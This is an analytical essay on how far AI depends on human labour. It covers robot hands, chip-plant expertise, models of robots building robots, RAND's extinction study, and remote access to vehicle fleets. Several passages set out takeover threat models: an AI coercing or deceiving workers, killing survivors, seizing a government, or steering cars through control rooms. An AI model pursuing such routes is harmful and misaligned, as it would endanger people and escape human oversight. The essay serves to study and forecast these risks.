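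The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

*Example: lighting a match*

In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, lighting one took her about four times as long. She could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbled repeatedly, dropped a match and could not pick it up from the table.

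The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to train robots largely on videos of people working, but these videos don't record what those receptors sense.

The companies base their hope on the success of machine learning with speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in each of those fields, engineers first found a way to convert the raw signal into a form that kept the important information. Speech recognition, for example, uses signal processing that telephone engineers developed to compress calls while keeping them intelligible. Nobody has an equivalent method for recording touch, storing it and replaying it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

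His argument is stronger evidence against training on video alone than against dexterous robots in general. He describes an MIT experiment in which a person wearing a glove moves an attached robot hand while the robot's touch sensors record what happens. If such methods improve, they could supply the missing data. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, notes that robots may be able to use other sensors in place of human touch, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for the limits of cameras.

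The woman in the Swedish laboratory did light the match, so poor touch may make robots slow at a task without making it impossible. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs. But if a robot took four times as long as a person, the same work would require four times as many robots or longer hours, and all of those robots would need repairs.

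### From a working robot to a billion of them

Lee thinks even a good robot takes a long time to spread. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles per hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. By 2026 the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

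As far as Lee can tell, Starship did not need a major breakthrough, at least in hardware. He suspects the company had to make its robots more reliable and easier to repair, and that the cost of having people maintain them left little profit. He sees a similar delay at Waymo, which has working driverless cars but will need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to a stock of 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. That is already fast growth, since going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, or one every 9 months over 10 years and every 18 months over 20. Much of the disagreement between Lee and forecasters who expect faster progress is therefore about when this growth will start. Lee thinks no existing humanoid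 is good enough to be the starting point.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work. They argue that the last step often takes decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines.

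Both arguments apply best to ordinary businesses with modest profits. A university can manage without lunch-delivery robots, but a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has a much stronger reason to automate. An AI or a government that wanted robots in order to gain power would also care less about whether the robots made money, though it would still have to build the factories and keep the robots working.

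### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the job and may be unable to put it into words.

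An AI without those workers might not have decades to replace them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. It adds that each step in making them depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and that other organisations have struggled to copy their expertise. If Lee's estimate is also right, an AI that killed the chipmakers would run out of working chips long before it could make new ones. Using spare chips or running fewer copies of itself would only delay this.

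However, the thought experiment removes the workers without warning. A patient AI could learn from them first, and companies would help it if they trained AI systems to run their plants. Lee allows for this possibility but doubts the gains would be large. He suspects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and that many of the remaining workers are there to fix machines when something unexpected happens.

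Lee also doubts that an AI could replace this experience by thinking harder. In the comments on another essay in Understanding AI, he says that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Simulations rely on simplifying assumptions, and suppliers may deliver parts that differ from their specifications. One reader objected that engineers do not build trial skyscrapers to see whether they collapse, because past data and simulations let them get a new design right first time. Better simulation would probably reduce the number of tests, but it would help least where nobody has recorded the relevant data, as Lee describes in chip plants.

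### The last 1 per cent of each job

Lee says that for most factory tasks, a company can already buy a simple robot that does 90 per cent of the work and is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid. The company then needs a person to put a box of parts beside the robot. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs this way, hire people for the rest and expand production.

The number of people AI needs depends as much on the industry's growth as on automation, so it could stay high even while robots did nearly all the physical work. Suppose that 10 million people do the physical work behind AI, and machines take over 99 per cent of it, leaving work for 100,000 people. If the AI industry then grows tenfold with the same methods, it will need a million people.

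This argument assumes that people are available and cost less than machines that could do the remaining work. To be self-sufficient, AI would need robots for tasks that companies have little reason to automate, and ordinary competition might never produce those robots. Lee would change his mind if sales of humanoid robots grew quickly, because that would suggest companies had found a replacement for human manual workers.

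### How many people AI needs today

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far robots could reduce the number. Cotra asks whether millions of robots could support an AI civilisation with only thousands of people to help them. Lee says no, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world, but he does not know whether they would require millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

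Some of the workers AI depends on are easy to identify. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians before they can open, and describes skilled labour as a constraint on the industry's growth. Other workers are far from any data centre and may not know that AI depends on them.

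Energy statistics give a rough check on the guess. The International Energy Agency counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024, of whom 22.6 million generate, transmit, distribute or store electricity, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts data centres' share of the world's electricity at about 1.5 per cent. The same share of the electricity workers would be about 340,000 people, and AI is only part of what data centres do.

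That is far below tens of millions, but it measures something different. A power station needs most of its crew even if a data centre uses only a small part of its output, and the crew need food, transport and medical care, which involve many more people. An estimate could therefore be much too low as a count of everyone who supports AI today. But an AI that wanted only to survive could abandon most of the grid and keep a few power stations running, so the same estimate could be much too high as a count of the people it needs.

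Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how many people, robots and power stations each part requires. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

The number of workers an AI needs matters because it could coerce a few thousand people much more easily than tens of millions. If one guard can watch 50 workers, a workforce of 5,000 would need 100 guards and might fit on one site, while a workforce of 20 million would need 400,000 guards spread across mines, ports and power stations in many countries. Cotra also worries about small numbers of willing defectors, who could replace coerced workers entirely if an AI needed only a few hundred people.

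Even so, a large workforce does not guarantee safety. Most workers would not need guards if they kept earning wages and did not know that their work supported a hostile AI. An AI that controlled a government could also use its existing police and officials.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) addresses AI's dependence on humans indirectly, by examining what an AI would have to do to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that he, together with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

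They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war:** even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humanity is too numerous and spread out.
- **Engineered disease:** pathogens could plausibly kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change:** a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them made without international monitors stopping it.

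Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team said an AI would need four things, two of which concern the physical-world bottleneck: control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants, and the ability to keep operating without people. Society would collapse before the last people died, so the AI would have to outlast its human maintainers and then act again to kill the survivors.

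This last stage is less demanding than Cotra's self-sufficiency. An AI that could not make new chips might still be able to kill the survivors before it stopped working, if it had enough spare chips, fuel and robots to last a few years.

The study did not rule out extinction, though much of it is reassuring. Vermeer's team thought each scenario would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they also found it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

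### What dependence protects

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how dependence on people limits AI. In the model, shocks repeatedly shrink the AI population. If only people can restore it, an AI population that harms people shrinks relative to the human population, and the harm weakens before people die out. If AI can restore itself and grow fast enough, its population grows without limit, and what happens to people depends on whether enough of the AI is aligned with them.

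In this model, dependence on human labour protects people even from an AI with no foresight, because the AI declines whether or not it foresees the danger. In reality, a fast pandemic could kill people before failing power stations stopped the AI that released it.

Survival of the species is also a low standard, because a collapse of civilisation might kill billions of people without causing extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself. The speaker argues that if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

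The sceptics' evidence has little bearing on an AI's ability to cause disruption, because cutting the power does not require robots that can repair a power line.

Lasting AI control is harder for proponents of this view to rule out, because an AI could govern while people still did the work. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply published a month after RAND's report, argues that an AI in control would have no need to hurry and could order some people to make weapons and use them against the rest. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems declare themselves the government and win a war with the help of people who side with them. They only later secretly build a robot economy that needs no people.

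These are stories, and neither explains how the AI would gain control, but they show how humans could lose control to an AI long before it could do without their labour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who put extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, only 1 to 5 years away. His forecast for loss of control is compatible with Lee's view of robot hands, repairs and chip plants.

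People might also find it hard to tell when AI had stopped depending on human labour. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and people still do a few tasks. Until those people stopped working, nobody would know for certain whether the AI could manage without them.

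## The view that robots building robots will soon end that dependence

Cotra agrees with Lee that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, but she expects machines to replace them much sooner. Other researchers have tried to calculate how quickly this could happen. Their main idea is that robots able to do any factory job could build more robots, along with the mines, factories and power stations that robots need. The supply of physical labour would then grow as fast as machines could copy themselves.

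### Cotra's milestone

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AIs as self-sufficient only if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after everyone on Earth suddenly died, starting with the chips, factories, power stations and robots already in place.

The AIs would have to do more than stay switched on. They might begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips, buildings and power stations. To continue for centuries, they would also have to replace raw materials that ran out, cope with pollution from their own factories and prepare for geomagnetic storms. An AI population that could keep running only by using up a ten-year store of spare parts would fail the test.

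The test depends on both what AI can do and what people have installed. Suppose an AI could run power stations through robots, but people still ran them all. If those people died, the AI might not build the robots in time. Cotra thinks this makes the milestone more useful, because she expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can. Anyone who doubts they will has a real disagreement with her about the future.

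AIs that intended to outlive humanity would first have to pass this test. Cotra notes that they could do so partly by deceiving or coercing people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret.

In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. Her forecast is a judgement rather than the result of a model. It rests on her expectations that companies will automate the physical and digital sides of AI production at the same time and that AI will become much more intelligent overall.

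### Her replies to Lee

Lee's main objections concern robot hands, repairs and unwritten skills. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says that today's humanoids probably lack good brains more than good bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars did. If she is right, better AI would make robots more useful even without new hardware. She is less sure about hands, and wants to know whether someone could build an excellent one for $100 million or whether nobody knows how.

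*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides some evidence for her view. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These cases show that a skilled operator can do a lot with crude hands. They are weaker evidence about cost, since remote control was worth paying for only where a person could not go.

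Cotra also argues that chip makers have strong reasons to automate. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and new plants elsewhere struggle to find trained staff. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable and that people will try to automate the work. He asks whether the plants are short of manual labor or of expertise that nobody has written down.

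She sees two ways for AI to acquire such expertise. Companies could train AI on the specific tasks because it would be profitable, or AI could become general enough to read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first way works only for tasks that someone has a reason to automate, and Collier, the moderator, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because their training was broad.

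She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate. This seems more plausible for a chip plant than for a mine or a national grid, where an AI company would be an outsider dealing with other owners and regulators.

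### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researchers who wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), expect physical production to speed up in three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour:** people do the physical work, while AI plans it, watches through cameras and advises each worker. This needs no new robots, so it would probably come first.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories:** machines gradually take over every physical job, including making more machines. No single robot would copy itself. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the whole network would reproduce.
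- **Nanotechnology:** very small machines build larger structures. Small objects are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb material faster.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains. Studies suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice might double output per worker. Top firms are about 3 times as productive as average ones, so better management might triple it. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken. Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which they round to 10.

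Each factor in the Forethought essay's estimate is near the top of the range the evidence supports. The essay's sources on firms imply a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times. Multiplying the low figures of 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, with no extra workers, gives a total gain of about 2.6 times. The gains may also overlap, because some firms do well by employing good workers. A reader of the essay doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

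Even a tenfold gain would leave AI dependent on people, though less on particular people. An AI that could coach almost anyone through a repair would have less need of the few who already knew how to do it, which would make workers easier to replace and therefore easier to control.

### How quickly robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of autonomous robots in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

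The method they trust more compares factories' output with their cost. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). They think AI management could make this 2 to 4 times faster, while other costs would slow it somewhat, so they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

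The other method estimates how long a robot's work would take to pay for another robot. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times as many hours, and if it were also twice as productive, it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but AI could replace the human planning and design that goes into each robot, which lowers it to about a year.

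The evidence for "about a year" is thin. Davidson and Hadshar describe their essay as a rough research note, and they end one appendix by estimating an initial doubling time of a few years. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

They also expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they produce more. They estimate that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three population doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The population would then grow 512-fold in just over five years.

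Such a trend cannot continue for long. Davidson and Hadshar extend it until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and their most aggressive calculation gives a final doubling time of less than a second, which is a good reason not to extend it so far. They prefer a lower limit on the doubling time of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats can multiply.

### Nanotechnology as a late stage or a short cut

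Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last because they expect factories to reach a limit on how fast they can build large objects. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe the nanotechnology stage as atomically precise manufacturing, or placing individual atoms where a design requires them.

Several of the essay's readers thought the order was wrong. One asked why an AI already far more intelligent than people would bother with clunky humanoids first. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in a biology laboratory to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on this happening before robots can run the whole supply chain. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some alternative to robots, but thinks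 it could take decades.

The calculations for robot factories do not apply to this route, because they start from the known prices of existing machines, and this route relies on machines that do not exist.

### Binder's model

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work, using only existing production methods. He begins with a simple reason investors would want to build such an economy.

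*Example: a robot that pays for itself*

A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work. If it runs day and night, that takes about six weeks.

The answer depends heavily on the robot's price and speed. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed would need 24 weeks, and one that cost $300,000 would need 14 months. The calculation leaves out electricity, computing and repairs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of his work, Binder says humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he expects mass production to lower the price.

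A six-week payback does not mean the economy could double in six weeks, because more robots would be of little use without more steelworks, machine tools and power stations. Binder therefore needs to know what every industry requires from every other.

Binder gets this from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom, then combines the answers. The latest detailed table covers 2017 and tracks 402 industries. It shows, for example, how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft and how much electricity goes into the aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry has and how quickly they wear out. He replaces the workers in each industry with robots and computing power.

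The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. If people consume nothing, each industry's output has three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

If every industry grows at the same rate, *g*, the new equipment needed each year equals *g* times the equipment already in place. The von Neumann rate is the highest *g* at which no industry runs short of anything.

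A one-industry economy might make $100 of goods a year with $80 of equipment. If it uses up $50 of those goods as inputs and $10 to replace old equipment, $40 is left for new equipment. Its maximum growth rate is then 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5 a year. For steady growth, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the rate, so this economy would double in about 17 months. With 402 industries, a computer has to find the maximum rate and the mix of industries that makes it possible.

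Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. The table shows how his estimate changes as he adds obstacles, assuming that factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
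| Plus time to build and install equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus goods for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption matters most, and the cost of robots makes little difference. Binder admits he cannot predict how much people would consume. In his August 2026 article he gives a simpler case, in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

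### The first build-out

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of US output today but would make up 17 per cent of the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift to such an economy would take. With machines running at their current hours, electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double and two more to double again. The robot population would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

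Binder's calculation of this path assumes that a single planner chooses every investment, keeps people's consumption at its present level and wants the fastest possible growth. Real investors would compete, make mistakes and wait to see whether the robots worked, so his figure is closer to a best case than a forecast.

If AI needed about four years to acquire enough robots and factories, it would have to be able to do nearly all human work by early 2032 to become self-sufficient by early 2036, the date in Cotra's forecast. It could reach that level later if companies had already built many of the machines, as she expects.

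Binder's results resemble Davidson and Hadshar's, but the similarity is weak confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar say Binder helped suggest their comparison of factory output with factory costs, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

### The AI that the models assume

Both models start after AI has learned to do human cognitive work. Davidson and Hadshar assume that this AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Binder assumes AGI that can compete with human workers on cost, and he wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to that. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned his results, he replied that he was assuming the research needed to create AI and robot workers was already done.

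Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is a reasonable argument about controlling the robot, but it does not show that anyone can make a cheap hand that lasts for years. The models estimate how long dependence on people might last after engineers had solved that problem, so they leave open whether Lee and Brooks are right about hardware.

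Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, reports that Davidson tentatively gave a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

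### Tasks that machines cannot do

Even if machines could do almost every task, the remaining ones might limit total output. The economists Jones and Tonetti build a model in which every task is essential, so unlimited output from some tasks still leaves total output finite. A car factory with unlimited engines and 1,000 windscreens can finish only 1,000 cars. *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes another model in which growth can stay limited for a similar reason, even when automation is nearly complete.

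Binder replies that workers would move to the tasks machines could not do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the whole workforce could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then, after a little over four doublings of production. He assumes that people can move and retrain. An office worker in Ohio could not quickly replace a technician in a Taiwanese chip plant, though AI coaching might help.

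His reply is a much better argument for fast growth than for self-sufficiency. An economy that had grown 20-fold in this way would employ as many people as before, all of them doing work that machines could not do. If they stopped working, production would stop. An AI could therefore control such an economy and still need people to survive.

### Delays, energy and chips

Construction time slows growth because money tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing. Binder counts about half the construction time as delay, because builders add materials gradually. With average delays of two years for buildings and three months for equipment, his growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.47 a year, so the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Slow construction alone would therefore not prevent rapid growth, since a two-year average delay implies buildings that take about four years to finish.

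Delays matter more as growth speeds up. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers more efficient production methods and doubling times of four to eight months, and he removes all the time companies spend on permits and administration. That is a large assumption, given Lee's point that local officials would want to know who was building a huge factory.

Energy could be a tighter limit. Binder estimates that growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil. At the costs he projects for 2030, an economy powered by solar panels and four hours of battery storage could double about every 18 months. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage was nowhere near enough, so a solar-powered economy would probably take longer to double.

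Another reader thought advanced chips might be a bottleneck. Binder answered that they make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not studied them in detail and conceded that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. Their share of total spending is a poor measure of their importance, because an AI cannot run without chips. Older kinds of chip would be easier to make in large numbers, and an AI might manage with those if it had enough electricity.

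### Skill that does not appear in the tables

Input-output tables show what a factory buys but not what its workers know. Binder's own evidence suggests that plants buying the same steel and machines often get very different results. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth produces about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the gap to things AI could improve, such as management and worker education, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement errors.

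Binder treats the gap as an opportunity, because AI might bring every plant closer to the best. But an AI that took over a plant without learning from its workers might start well below the average. Suppose inexperienced robots in the one-industry economy above got 20 per cent less output from the same inputs and equipment. Output would fall from $100 to $80. Inputs and replacements would still take $60, leaving $20 for growth instead of $40, so the growth rate would halve. If the robots got 40 per cent less, nothing would remain for growth, and with any larger loss the economy would shrink until it failed.

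A shortage of skill would therefore do much more harm than expensive robots would. But Cotra expects AI to learn each job while people are still doing it, and if that happened, the harm might be small or temporary.

Leontief's record gives some reason to trust the tables. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. But American factories in 1950 still had experienced workers, so his success does not show that the tables would work for factories run entirely by machines.

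### Whether people would allow it

Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and a country that refused them would fall behind countries that allowed them. This argument is weaker if a few firms control something every robot economy needs. Advanced chips depend on a handful of suppliers, so governments that agreed to restrict those suppliers could affect factories in countries outside the agreement.

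Military competition would make such an agreement hard to reach. Binder notes that if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. It would also need fewer workers and soldiers, so its rulers would depend less on their citizens. Davidson and Hadshar add that faster growth would let a misaligned AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure.

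Such an AI would not need to hide its factories if companies and governments were building them anyway and putting AI in charge. People would have the most power to stop it during the first build-out, while they still maintained the grid and did the jobs that robots could not yet do. Once output was doubling every year, a government that took two years to agree on limits would face four times as many machines as when talks began.

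## Vehicles and drones

Robots do not yet build robots in large numbers, so an AI trying to control machines today would have to use those already on the roads and in the air. Companies run roughly 10,000 to 12,000 driverless taxis worldwide. Drones and ordinary cars that accept software updates from their manufacturers are far more numerous, but most are harder to direct remotely.

### How many driverless taxis there are

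*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives a nearer target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The cars are concentrated in a few places. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures that put more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Four other cities had only dozens each.

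Two Chinese companies publish exact or nearly exact counts of their driverless vehicles. Pony.ai's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, reports 2,768 driverless taxis and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports about 4,100 driverless vehicles, of which more than 2,300 are taxis. WeRide also runs buses and street sweepers. Some of the taxis still carry staff. In Zagreb, for example, Pony.ai began a ride service in April 2026 but did not start trial rides without staff on board until September.

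*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's Apollo Go fleet drove about 34 million kilometres between July and September, but Baidu's third-quarter results do not give the fleet's size. Over the same three months, Waymo's roughly 2,200 cars in California drove 33.3 million miles, or about 265 kilometres per car per day. At that rate, Baidu would have needed about 1,400 working cars, or 2,800 if each drove half as far per day. Neither estimate includes the cars that were parked in Wuhan for part of that period after a breakdown in March.

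| Company | Driverless taxis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | October 2026 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 | 31 October 2026 |
| Baidu | 1,400 to 2,800 in use (rough estimate) | July to September 2026 |
| Tesla | Far fewer than Waymo | October 2026 |

Tesla began offering autonomous rides only in 2025, and Stumpf writes that it is not close to Waymo's scale.

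### Ordinary cars that accept updates

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the fix over the air, so most owners did not have to visit a garage. The update covered nearly 200 times as many cars as there are driverless taxis in the table.

An update of this kind can change how a car brakes, steers or charges, and a harmful one could stop the car from starting. An update could not make most cars driverless, because they lack the sensors and computers to drive themselves safely, and their manufacturers have no control room from which to steer them. A person is also usually at the wheel, and in most cars the brake pedal still has a hydraulic connection to the brakes.

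Cars with advanced driver-assistance systems fall between ordinary cars and driverless taxis. They can steer and brake for themselves on many roads, but the driver has to be ready to take over. WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 of these systems by the end of September 2026, more than 40 for each of its taxis. An AI that could push an update to them would reach many more cars than it could through the taxis, but would have less control over each.

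### What a fleet operator can do

A fleet operator has four main powers over its cars:

- It can decide where they go. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and then let them back gradually, as Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports.
- It can stop the service. On 1 April 2026 Baidu stopped taking bookings for every car in Wuhan.
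- It can replace the software that drives them.
- It can advise a car that has met something it does not understand.

The company with these powers may not own the cars. WeRide says that abroad it concentrates on the technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the fleet and run the rest of the business. It has about 600 taxis in the Middle East. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) describes similar partnerships across the Chinese industry. A city might therefore license three local taxi companies that all rely on the same supplier's software.

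Remote advice takes little labour on an ordinary day. Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Hubbard's figures, from California's utilities regulator, show 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which remote staff helped a car. That is about one stop every 200 miles, and less than one per car per day. At this rate, one assistant's 43 cars would need help about once every 40 minutes. The true workload may be higher, since staff may also advise cars that have not stopped.

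Teleoperation would take far more people, because each moving car needs somebody's full attention. Stumpf writes that Waymo needs teleoperators to steer its cars out of traffic jams, but Waymo says its staff only give advice, which the cars can reject. An AI that gained access to a control room with full teleoperation could steer any car directly, and it could avoid the staffing limit by running one copy of itself for each car. Network delays and speed caps would still restrict it.

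### Access to ordinary vehicles: the Jeep and the Yutong bus

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway near St Louis, a demonstration he described in Wired. From a house about ten miles away, the researchers turned on the wipers and radio, then cut the car's power so that it slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse at low speed.

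Miller and Valasek got into the car through a flaw in its internet-connected entertainment system. Their demonstration affected one car for minutes, but other models had the same flaw, and within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company could not send the repair over the air, so it posted owners a USB stick to install it themselves. Meanwhile, changes on the mobile network blocked the researchers' access to the cars. The case is good evidence that one flaw can affect a very large number of vehicles, but weaker evidence that somebody could have controlled them all at once, because the researchers never tried to.

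In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region in Norway, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, taking them underground to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus through the mobile network, without hacking it, to update the software and diagnose faults. This access extended to the systems controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air.

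No bus stopped unexpectedly, so there was no outage to measure, and Ruter did not accuse Yutong of misusing its access. Yutong said it used the data for maintenance and to improve its vehicles. Ruter found that it could disconnect the bus from the network fairly easily. Disconnecting a bus means losing remote repairs and updates, which may be why few operators do it before they have a reason to worry.

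### When a fleet stops: San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

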